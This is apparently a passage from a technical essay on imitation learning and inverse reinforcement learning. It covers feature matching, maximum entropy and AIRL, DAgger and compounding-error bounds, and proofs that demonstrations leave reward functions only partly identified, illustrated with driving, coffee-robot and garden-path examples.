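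The learner was better than the bad driver only by the designer's standards. The driver intended to crash, and the method ignored that intention because the designer had fixed in advance which features were good and which were bad. This is desirable when the driver wants to crash, but if the designer declares that more speed is always better, the same method will produce an imitator that drives at 100 from a demonstrator who has good reasons for driving at 50. When it is uncertain whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, any gain on one is a loss on its negative, so v* falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the demonstrator.

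### Choosing the least committed behaviour

Many behaviours share the same feature averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the one that adds no preferences beyond what the averages require. This is the distribution P over trajectories that matches the averages and has the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is larger the more evenly P spreads its probability.

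The maximum has to satisfy two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average of each feature count f(τ) equals the demonstrator's. The usual way to handle constraints is to give each one a multiplier, here λ for the total and θ for the list of averages. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives:

−log P(τ) − 1 + λ + θ·f(τ) = 0

and therefore:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

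where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ·f(τ) is the sum of each feature count times its multiplier. That sum has the same form as the return in Abbeel and Ng's method, so Ziebart and colleagues read θ as the weights of a reward function. A trajectory with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as probable. To find θ, a program compares averages. If the demonstrator makes fewer left turns than the current model, it lowers the weight for left turns, and it continues until all the averages agree.

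Reading θ as a reward is an interpretation, since θ entered the derivation only to enforce the match. The interpretation is right if the probability that people choose an option rises exponentially with its reward, and if the features cover what they care about. If the driver who always goes at 50 can choose only 0, 50 or 100, and only average speed is matched, the least committed behaviour is to go at each speed a third of the time, and the weight on speed is zero. Read as a reward, that weight implies that the driver doesn't care about speed, even though the driver never departs from 50.

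With better features, maximising the inferred reward can produce better driving than was recorded. Suppose the driver goes at 50 for 98% of the time and slips to 0 or to 100 for 1% each. With speed and squared speed as features, the maximum-entropy model matches those percentages, and its reward for either slip is 4.6 points lower than for going at 50. A policy that maximises this reward never slips. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey found something similar with a simulated helicopter. They inferred a cost function from five imperfect attempts to hover and computed the optimal controller for it. Measured by the original cost function, that controller always did at least as well as the attempts, and often better. This works for random slips, but if a driver always brakes late because of misjudging distances, the method will infer a preference for late braking.

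Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used in training, the most likely route under their model shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

### Taking chance into account

The exponential formula is exact when every action has one certain result. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's score by the probability of its chance events, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a small example in which this fails, because the formula treats good luck as something a person can choose. A driver can take a safe road, which always reaches the goal for a reward of 1, or a shortcut, which reaches the goal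 half the time and otherwise ends somewhere with a reward of −100. The safe trip scores e¹, the lucky shortcut half of that and the unlucky one almost nothing, so the formula predicts that the driver will take the shortcut one time in three. Making the bad outcome worse would barely lower that figure.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this by maximising causal entropy, which is the uncertainty of each action given only what the driver knows at the time. The resulting policy comes from three equations:

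Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation averages over the possible next outcomes before exponentiating. Without discounting, the shortcut is then worth −49.5 and the safe road 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about 10⁻²². Researchers still use the corrected principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

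### Keeping a reward for use elsewhere

One reason to infer a reward is to use it in a new place. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. GAIL leaves no such reward behind. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to leave one. The training loop is GAIL's, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

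D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and π(a | s) is the imitator's probability of the action, which the program supplies. The imitator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). When the imitator matches the demonstrator, D is ½ everywhere, as in GAIL, but here f must then equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, so it retains information about the demonstrator's behaviour.

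On its own, f would still be a poor guide to a new environment. If a taxi driver turns left at a junction because the airport is that way, f scores that action, so it gives turning left a high score. If roadworks then swap the two roads, a taxi that follows f will drive away from the airport. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts, g(s) and γh(s′) − h(s). The function g scores being in a state, such as being at the airport, and h measures how promising each state is, given the current roads. Along any endless route, the discounted total of the second part equals −h of the starting state, so it can't affect which route is best. After training, the designer discards h and trains a new policy on g with the new roads.

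Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. Gleave and Toyer call these conditions strong. Training has to reach the best possible solution, each action in a given state must have only one possible result, and every pair of states must be connected by a chain in which each state shares a predecessor with the next. A grid on which each move goes to a neighbouring square fails the last condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so no black square shares a predecessor with a white one. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots and Atari games satisfy this condition.

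Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state environment that has the required chain but in which g can still be wrong. Chance helps decide the next state in their example, so it doesn't contradict the version for deterministic environments, but chance also affects what happens on roads and in kitchens. They also show that the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm matters, because one that adds a bonus for varied actions leaves traces of the old policy in g.

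The true reward must also depend only on the state. This works for goals such as reaching the airport, but not for a person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences, because that person objects to the action itself. Unless the state includes a record of lies told, g can't represent that objection.

### From a few averages to the whole distribution

With three possible speeds, a designer could use one feature per speed, equal to 1 when the car is at that speed and 0 otherwise. The averages of these features are the proportions of time at each speed, so matching them matches the whole distribution of speeds. Matching the average speed and the average squared speed would also match the whole distribution. With n possible speeds, the designer would need to match the averages of the first n − 1 powers of speed.

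The same works for any finite environment. With one feature for each state-action pair, the feature averages are the visitation distribution. Abbeel and Ng point out that the method can then learn any reward function. Each visitation distribution fits one policy, so matching it also fixes the imitator's actions in every state it visits. One feature per complete trajectory would also capture behaviour that depends on memory, such as the habit of filling exactly three mugs.

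Swamy and colleagues describe these methods in a single framework. A discriminator picks the function, from a chosen set, whose average differs most between the imitator and the demonstrator, and the imitator learns to reduce that difference. The framework gives apprenticeship learning when the set is small and something close to GAIL when it is very rich. If the set contains the true reward, an imitator that matches every average exactly earns the same return as the demonstrator.

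Matching a larger set of features generally takes more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested a grid of 16,384 cells with only 64 features, one for each block of 256 cells, and their imitator approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. An imitator that repeated the recorded action in cells the demonstrator had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. A weight learned for a block applies to every cell in it, including cells the demonstrator never entered, which would not happen with one feature per cell.

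A rich set of features can require more demonstrations than the theory suggests. In Syed and Schapire's guarantee, the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but the reward weights must add up to 1. If each of 1,000 cells has its own feature and a reward of 1, the weights add up to 1,000, so the same errors in the feature averages can lead to a thousand times as much lost reward.

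### Who chooses the features

Abbeel and Ng justify their method by arguing that people find it easier to list what matters than to say how much each thing matters. That seems right for highway driving. But the list is itself a claim about which aspects of conduct matter, and it usually comes from the designer rather than the demonstrator.

If the designer leaves a property off the list, the imitator's behaviour can vary in that property as long as the listed averages still match. Maximum entropy makes this worse by spreading behaviour over whatever the list leaves open. Suppose the coffee robot's list covers only the fullness of the mug and the time taken. Even if Flores kept the spout well away from people in every recording, matching these averages wouldn't require the robot to do the same.

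Matching an average is also a judgement, because it leaves out how the total is distributed. If a clerk gives every customer ten minutes and an imitator gives half of them twenty minutes and the rest none, their averages match, but the imitator is much less fair. Adding squared minutes as a feature would reveal the difference, as squared speed did, but a designer would add it only if they thought fairness worth measuring.

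Sometimes the available data determine which features are used. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but their 22 features came from a road database and covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. A low inferred reward for hard left turns could reflect danger, delay or stress. The reason hardly matters for predicting a taxi's route, but it would matter for planning routes for a driverless car, because the car doesn't experience stress.

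Researchers have tried to automate the choice of features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built features automatically, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification from matching feature averages no longer applies to non-linear rewards of this kind, although such rewards seem to work well in practice. The designer still chooses the network's inputs, and the demonstrations determine which distinctions it is trained to make. If no child appears in the recordings, nothing in them would lead the network to learn a feature for children.

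A longer list of features isn't always better. Each new feature can close a loophole, but it also gives the imitator one more thing to reproduce. If the list includes every property, the method is back to matching visits, including people's slips. Designers also don't always know which features to add. A designer would include the average that exposes the imitator with mixed views on privacy and honesty only if they already suspected that the two attitudes are correlated.

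## Proofs about performance where the demonstrations were given

An imitator with exactly the same action probabilities as the demonstrator earns the same return. Real imitators make mistakes, and the return they lose depends as much on what follows a mistake as on how often they make one.

Suppose two delivery robots have learned a route by behavioural cloning, and each takes a wrong turn with probability 1% at every step on the route. The first can never find its way back, so it is still on the route after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, and over 100 steps it spends on average about 37% of its time off the route. The second always returns at once and spends about 1% of its time off the route. Cloning gives both robots the same score, since they differ only off the route.

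| Length of run | Steps off the route, never returning | Steps off the route, returning at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |

Doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the first robot's losses, because the robot has more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose each time it does.

### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this kind of growth is the worst that can happen. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let e be the clone's average probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the demonstrator's states. Then:

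clone's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²e

No better bound holds for every environment, because e is an average over the run and the mistakes may all come at the start. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, a clone could go wrong at the first step in 10% of runs and at no other time. Each of those runs loses 100 steps, so the average loss is 10, which is T²e. For the delivery robot, the bound is not useful because T²e is 100, the length of the whole run.

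Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run it and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again on the whole collection and return to step 2.

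At the end, the designer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. The demonstrator can also take control for some steps in early rounds, since a poor imitator would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one never reaches. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator, and it did better than earlier methods on both.

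DAgger would give the coffee robot the data that Flores deleted, because the robot would spill coffee and Flores would say what to do about the wet counter.

The guarantee also changes: if e is now the error rate in the imitator's own states, the extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If Flores can wipe up any spill in three steps, u is about 3. If the robot can smash the mug, u may be close to T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. The error rate also has to be low in the odd states that half-trained imitators reach, which is harder to learn than good pouring, and Flores has to stay available for many rounds of questions.

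### Three kinds of average

The earlier bound for feature averages had no quadratic term. If the imitator's averages are all close to the demonstrator's, its return is close too. Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by treating all these methods as matching moments, their term for averages of functions of behaviour. The methods differ in which functions they average and in whether they average them over the demonstrator's states or the imitator's.

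Some of the functions are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from now on if an agent takes action a in state s and a specified policy takes control afterwards. The gap between the demonstrator's return and the imitator's can then be written in three ways, all of them exact:

- as the difference between their total rewards
- as a sum over the demonstrator's states, comparing the values of the two agents' actions on the assumption that the imitator is in control afterwards
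- as a sum over the imitator's states, comparing the values of the two agents' actions on the assumption that the demonstrator is in control afterwards

Nobody knows the true reward or the true action values, so a discriminator again searches a chosen class of functions for the largest mismatch. Let e be the mismatch per step that remains, after scaling the functions to a common range. If the class contains the true function, the guarantees, leaving out constant factors, are:

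| What the method matches | What it needs besides recordings | Largest loss of return | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Runs in the environment | eT | GAIL, apprenticeship learning |
| Action values in the demonstrator's states | Nothing | eT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Action values in the imitator's states | Runs in the environment, and a demonstrator who answers questions | eHT | DAgger |

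Methods that match visits or feature averages therefore belong in the first row, and methods that match recorded actions belong in the second.

The power of T in each bound depends on how large the matched functions can be. The reward at one step is at most 1, so a mismatch of e can reduce the reward by at most about e per step and eT in total. An action value covers the rest of the run and can be as large as T, so the same mismatch, scaled to that range, can reduce the reward by eT per step and eT² in total. If the demonstrator takes over after each mistake, the loss from each one is at most H, the recovery constant, which plays the same role as u in the bound for DAgger.

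Swamy and colleagues show that the first two bounds are tight with an environment they call Cliff. The demonstrator always walks safely along the top. One wrong step sends the walker over the edge, where it stays for the rest of the run. Take T = 100 and e = 0.001 again:

- A reward-matching method compares whole runs, so it counts the wrong step and also every later step at the bottom. To keep the average mismatch down to 0.001, the imitator can fall at the first step in at most about 0.1% of runs. It loses 0.1 steps' worth of reward on average, which is eT.
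- Cloning compares actions only at the top, where the demonstrator is. An imitator that falls at the first step in 10% of runs and makes no other mistakes has the same average mismatch of 0.001. It loses 10 steps' worth, which is eT².

Querying the demonstrator doesn't improve the guarantee in the cliff example, because the demonstrator can't climb back up either and H is about T. It helps where a person could recover from a mistake but the clone, trained without recordings of recovery, might keep making mistakes.

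Reward matching, in the first row, has the lowest guaranteed loss and needs no further help from the demonstrator, but its bound takes e as given, and reaching a small e may be hard. On some tasks without recovery, an imitator that errs at a fixed rate loses an amount of order T² whatever method trained it, so reward matching can succeed there only by making errors rarer as runs get longer. It also has to search over whole sequences of actions. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, and every choice leading somewhere new, there are over a million sequences. A method that matches action values can treat each step separately, so it has only 40 options to search.

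The quadratic loss is not typical of cloning either. In Swamy and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, cloning also recovered the best policy when it had enough demonstrations, although their reward-matching method needed far fewer on one running task. In another test, a simulated drone had to learn to fly through a forest from a demonstrator who dodged some trees to the left and others to the right. DAgger matched the average of left and right and flew into the first tree, and asking the demonstrator for more answers did not fix this. A variant that matched moments focused on avoiding trees, regardless of direction, got through.

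### How cloning can avoid the penalty for long runs

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the log loss can do better than the quadratic bound. Their argument is simplest for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state.

If the demonstrator and the imitator are both asked for an action at every step of a run, the run counts as a mismatch if their choices ever differ. Until the first difference, it doesn't matter which of them is in control, because both would do the same thing. The probability of a mismatch is therefore the same in the demonstrator's runs as in the imitator's. The older argument measured errors one step at a time in the demonstrator's states, so it also needed a correction for the imitator reaching different states, which is unnecessary here. In a run with no mismatch, the imitator earns what the demonstrator would have earned. In a run with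 a mismatch, it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. So the expected loss is at most R times the probability of a mismatch.

Minimising the log loss maximises the probability of complete recordings, and Foster and colleagues use this to bound the error over whole runs. With n demonstrations, M policies that the imitator could learn and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, they obtain:

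loss of return ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

The length of the run doesn't appear. Suppose the reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, the imitator chooses among a million policies, and δ is 5%. With 1,400 demonstrations, it completes the task at most 10 percentage points less often than the demonstrator, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. (Real networks can represent infinitely many policies, and the proof extends to them with a different measure of complexity.)

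This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell or Swamy and colleagues, because the errors are different quantities. The delivery robot that never returns errs at 1% of steps, but it goes wrong somewhere in 63% of its 100-step runs. By Foster and colleagues' argument, it could therefore lose up to 63 steps, and it actually loses 37. To go wrong in only 1% of runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step. The older results limit the loss that a given per-step error could cause, while Foster and colleagues study how small the error over a whole run becomes after n demonstrations.

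Their result also requires that the imitator be able to represent the demonstrator's policy and apply much the same rule at every step, as a language model does when it uses one network for every token. A long recording then provides many examples of a single rule. If each step has its own unrelated rule, log(M) grows with T, and the loss can again be quadratic in T when every step carries a reward. In that case, DAgger can do better than cloning.

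Even when the conditions hold, R usually grows with T if every step gives a reward, so the total loss still grows in proportion to the length of the run. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general, even if it can question the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to repair. For a demonstrator whose choices vary, as most people's do, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations.

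In the experiments, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider, but they did on a text task in which the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. This fits the theory, because longer strings require a more complex policy. It also shows that long tasks can be harder than short ones even when the bound does not depend on T, the length of the run.

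### Actions on a continuous scale

As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, both the quadratic bound and the log-loss result rely on the imitator choosing exactly the right action most of the time. A language model can produce the same token as the demonstrator, but an imitator with continuous actions can keep getting closer to the right action without matching it exactly. A robot arm that should tilt the pot by 31.4 degrees will tilt it by 31.4001, and by a strict count it is wrong at every step.

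The consequences can provably be much worse than quadratic. In one construction, the effect of a small push on the system dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it, so the system looks easy to control. Suppose an imitator reacts smoothly to the current state alone, with any added randomness the same in every state. Its error in use can still exceed its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows like 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200.

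The proof pairs two possible environments with two demonstrators, and the data are too limited to tell the pairs apart. Each demonstrator keeps their own environment steady but would destabilise the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be imitating anyone. Any simple imitator that copies the demonstrator well will destabilise one of the two environments, and small errors there will compound. This holds for any method of learning from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, unless the imitator can interact with the environment or already knows how it works.

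The proof does not cover several common robotics techniques, including action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before observing again, and diffusion models, generative networks that can represent several distinct options instead of their average. On a simulated version of the hard system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, which shows how artificial the system is. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also has continuous actions, and its losses did not grow with the length of the run. Errors can therefore grow exponentially in a system that looks harmless, but this is far from inevitable.

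Better data can also help: Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy together with chunking. Flores spreads his data when he moves the mug around and narrows it when he deletes a recording of a spill. If the system is already unstable, like a pole balanced on end, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

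### Imitators that cannot represent the demonstrator

When a small language model is too simple to copy a large one, training it with log loss may not produce the closest approximation it can represent.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures closeness between distributions of complete texts by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over texts of (√p − √q)². It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no text in common. If the best available model is at a distance of 0.0001 from the true distribution and texts are 1,000 tokens long, minimizing the log loss may select a model at a distance of about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The ratio between these distances grows in proportion to the length of the text, and more data doesn't remove the gap.

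The paper also proves that every method that adds up separate losses for each token can suffer a penalty of this order. This result is of limited concern because the proof uses an example in which the best model's error is 2⁻ᵀ, far too small to matter for a long text. Another method avoids the penalty by comparing every candidate policy with every rival on complete recordings, which shows that the recordings contain enough information to find a good imitator, but the computation is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the penalty constant as texts get longer, even for a simple class of language models.

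A close match to the demonstrator limits the imitator's loss under any reward. In text generation, if the prompts come from the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the largest possible loss over all rewards between 0 and 1 equals the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of |p − q| over complete texts, where p and q are the probabilities of each text under the demonstrator and the imitator.

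Robots face a similar problem when their bodies or senses differ from a person's. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare it to learning from someone who can walk a tightrope better than the learner can. Some forms of inverse reinforcement learning save computation by starting the learner from states in which the demonstrator did well, and improving its policy only near those states. Practising there helps the learner little if it would fall off the rope. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that these methods still avoid compounding errors if the learner can represent certain improved policies. They also use additional recorded data to widen the range of starting states.

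### What interaction adds

If the imitator can represent the demonstrator, questioning the demonstrator has less value than researchers once thought. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a larger benefit when it can't. They ask what an imitator must be able to represent for efficient learning to be possible in general:

| What the imitator can represent | With recordings alone | With a demonstrator to question |
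|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The demonstrator's action values | No | Yes |
| The demonstrator's policy | Yes | Yes |

Action values can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose there are a hundred equally good ways to grip the pot, and Flores chooses among them according to a complicated habit. A policy that copies him has to represent that habit, but his action values are the same for all hundred grips.

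Swamy and colleagues' bound for reward matching is consistent with the first row because it assumes the imitator has already achieved a good match. An imitator that knows the reward can tell which states are good but not which actions lead to them. In Viano and colleagues' worst case, the number of trials it needs to learn those actions grows with the number of states.

Their method, OVI, trains the policy one step at a time. It runs the part already learned, asks the demonstrator for an action in each state it reaches, and then searches for the action-value function that gives the demonstrator's choices the largest advantage over the imitator's. The imitator shifts towards actions with higher values under this function, and the search repeats.

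Viano and colleagues compared OVI with cloning and DAgger on four simulated control tasks. The demonstrator was a network with 64 units in each of its two hidden layers, and the imitators had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the imitator shrank, while OVI did well even with 2. They also tested OVI and DAgger in an artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies. OVI quickly reached the demonstrator's return there, but its distribution of trajectories came no closer to the demonstrator's during training. DAgger's trajectories did come closer, but its return improved more slowly.

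OVI succeeds by copying less, which is efficient if the habits it ignores are irrelevant. But two actions can have equal value in the training environment and very different value elsewhere. For example, if nobody stands near Encord's counter during training, pouring with the spout towards the room is as good as pouring towards the wall. An imitator that matches only return therefore need not keep Flores's habit of facing the wall.

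*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies imitators that can't question the demonstrator but can interact with the environment and learn a model of how it works. It finds that this interaction helps most when there are few demonstrations compared with the complexity of the possible models. Foster and colleagues give a case in which the imitator can question the demonstrator but has to explore on purpose. One state reveals which of two policies the demonstrator is following, but the demonstrator never goes there, so recordings don't include it. DAgger doesn't seek it out either. An imitator that visits this state and asks the demonstrator one question can learn the whole policy.

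### A changed environment

All the bounds above compare the imitator with the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so they guarantee nothing if that environment changes.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) show formally in *Learning When to Stop* that if the demonstrator's states in the new environment don't overlap with those in the training environment, even infinitely many training demonstrations can't determine what the demonstrator would do there. An imitator that has to act anyway may do arbitrarily badly.

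One method obtains a guarantee by letting the imitator stop. The imitator has full recordings from the training environment and recordings of the same demonstrator in a new one, but the new recordings show only states, not actions, as dashcam footage shows the road but not the driver's hands. The method finds the policies that fit the training data, chooses one to run and picks a small group of the others as checks. The imitator stops as soon as any check disagrees with the chosen policy about the next action. With enough recordings, it seldom stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does nearly as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

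The proof counts only penalties before the stop. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but not for a robot that freezes with the pot tilted, because the pot will keep pouring.

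## Proofs about what behaviour leaves undecided about values

Recordings may not show what the demonstrator would do in a new environment, so a designer might infer the demonstrator's reward function from them and have the machine maximize that instead. This works only if the recordings determine the reward function, and in general they don't, even if they are complete and contain no mistakes.

Suppose a walker can reach a shed by a short route of 4 steps, which crosses a flower bed, or by a gravel path of 6 steps. The walker always takes the gravel. Two reward functions that would explain this are:

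- the flower reward: −1 for each step and −10 for crossing flowers
- the gravel reward: −1 for each step and +4, once, for using gravel

They come apart when someone digs up the flowers:

| | Return on the short route | Return on the gravel path | Walker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower reward, flowers present | −14 | −6 | Gravel |
| Gravel reward, flowers present | −4 | −2 | Gravel |
| Flower reward, flowers gone | −4 | −6 | Short route |
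| Gravel reward, flowers gone | −4 | −2 | Gravel |

More recordings from the original garden wouldn't help tell the two rewards apart. Matching visits instead of actions wouldn't help either, because a perfect match of either one gives the same policy, and that policy fits both rewards. An imitator trained by cloning has no explicit reward, but it still has to go one way or the other once the flowers are gone, and the recordings don't determine which. Similarly, language models can learn different values from the same training data.

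Real walkers sometimes take the worse route, and how often they do so is evidence about their reward. Most proofs about reward inference assume a noisy demonstrator, who errs more often when less is at stake. As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its return, so with two routes the probability of taking the worse one is 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between their returns. Under the flower reward the gap is 8, so the walker would take the short route 0.03% of the time, compared with 12% under the gravel reward, where the gap is 2. A hundred walks would probably be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

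But if we divide the flower reward by 4, so that each step subtracts 0.25 points and crossing flowers subtracts 2.5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the prediction rises to the same 12%. With the flowers gone, this walker would take the short route 62% of the time, compared with 12% under the gravel reward. The frequencies can rule out a walker who cares strongly about flowers, but not one who cares a quarter as much about both flowers and distance.

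### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes any constant reward, because every policy is optimal for it. A demonstrator who never errs shows only which actions are best, not how much better they are.

A noisy demonstrator shows more, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is still missing. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to one. That leaves 10 free numbers, one per state. Every reward that fits the policy π has the form:

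f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

Here λ is the demonstrator's noise level, which the learner has to know, and v, the value the demonstrator places on being in a given state, can be any function of the state. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action depends only on how often the demonstrator takes it, so the demonstrator wants only to act as they do. With other choices of v, the demonstrator takes the same actions to reach something good later. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

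The terms in v are an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ of the state. Shaping, including the term that AIRL discards, can't change which route is best. In the original garden, the weakened flower reward and the gravel reward differ only by shaping. The gravel reward is half a point lower on both routes, so the difference between the routes is the same under either reward.

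Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. This exposes another ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. It covers any change to the reward that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. If a path leads to a pond or a bench with equal probability, then +1 for the pond and −1 for the bench has the same average as the reverse. The definition also allows any reward for an event that never happens in training. In the original garden, nobody can step on bare earth where the flowers are, so rewards of −1 and −1,000 for doing so fit the recordings equally well.

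These two ambiguities are the only ones under the standard models of a noisy demonstrator with a known noise level. There are many more for a demonstrator who never errs, because any reward with the same optimal actions fits the behaviour equally well.

If the environment stays the same and the model of the demonstrator's noise is right, a reward inferred from a noisy demonstrator ranks every policy as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour under that noise model differ only in these ways.

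### A new environment

The guarantee fails as soon as the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, with no limit on its form or size.
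- S′-redistribution makes no difference to the demonstrator's behaviour. This holds for a perfectly rational demonstrator and for both standard kinds of noisy one.
- The new environment's transition probabilities differ from the training environment's for at least one action in one state.

Then, no matter what the demonstrator does in training or how much data the learner has, the rewards that fit include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

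Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land one square straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for either diagonal, while a second gives −3 for landing straight and 3 for either diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 under both. If steps to the left have the opposite values and other landings are worth nothing, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish the two rewards. Without the slipping, a step to the right always lands straight, so it is worth 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second.

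A tiny change in the environment could do as much damage because the rewards can be as large as we like. Suppose that in training a step leads to a wet tile or a dry one with equal probability. A reward of 1,000 for dry and −1,000 for wet averages zero, and so does the reverse. If the odds in the new environment are 51 to 49 in favour of dry, the averages become 20 and −20, which may outweigh the rewards for everything else the agent could do.

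Skalse and Abate prove the same thing for a change in the discount factor, provided that potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour and that in some state the choice of action affects what happens next. To see why, suppose the demonstrator can borrow 90 points now and repay 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment counts for 90, so the demonstrator is indifferent to borrowing, and would also be indifferent to lending on the same terms. An agent that pursues the inferred reward with a discount factor of 0.8 gains 10 points from borrowing and loses 10 from lending, and the recordings don't show whether the option is to borrow or to lend.

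These are worst cases. A person who loves stepping diagonally and hates stepping straight would be strange, and a learner that prefers simple rewards would give that possibility little weight. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple, it may be enough to rule out error among the simple rewards. But the flower reward and the gravel reward are both simple, and a person might plausibly have either.

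### Watching the demonstrator in more than one place

Seeing one walk through the garden without flowers would help a lot to distinguish the two rewards. More generally, Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees a noisy demonstrator's complete policy in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. Each environment allows its own set of shaping terms, which gives a set of candidate rewards, and the true reward must be in both sets. If the only shaping terms the two environments share are constants, only the constant remains undecided.

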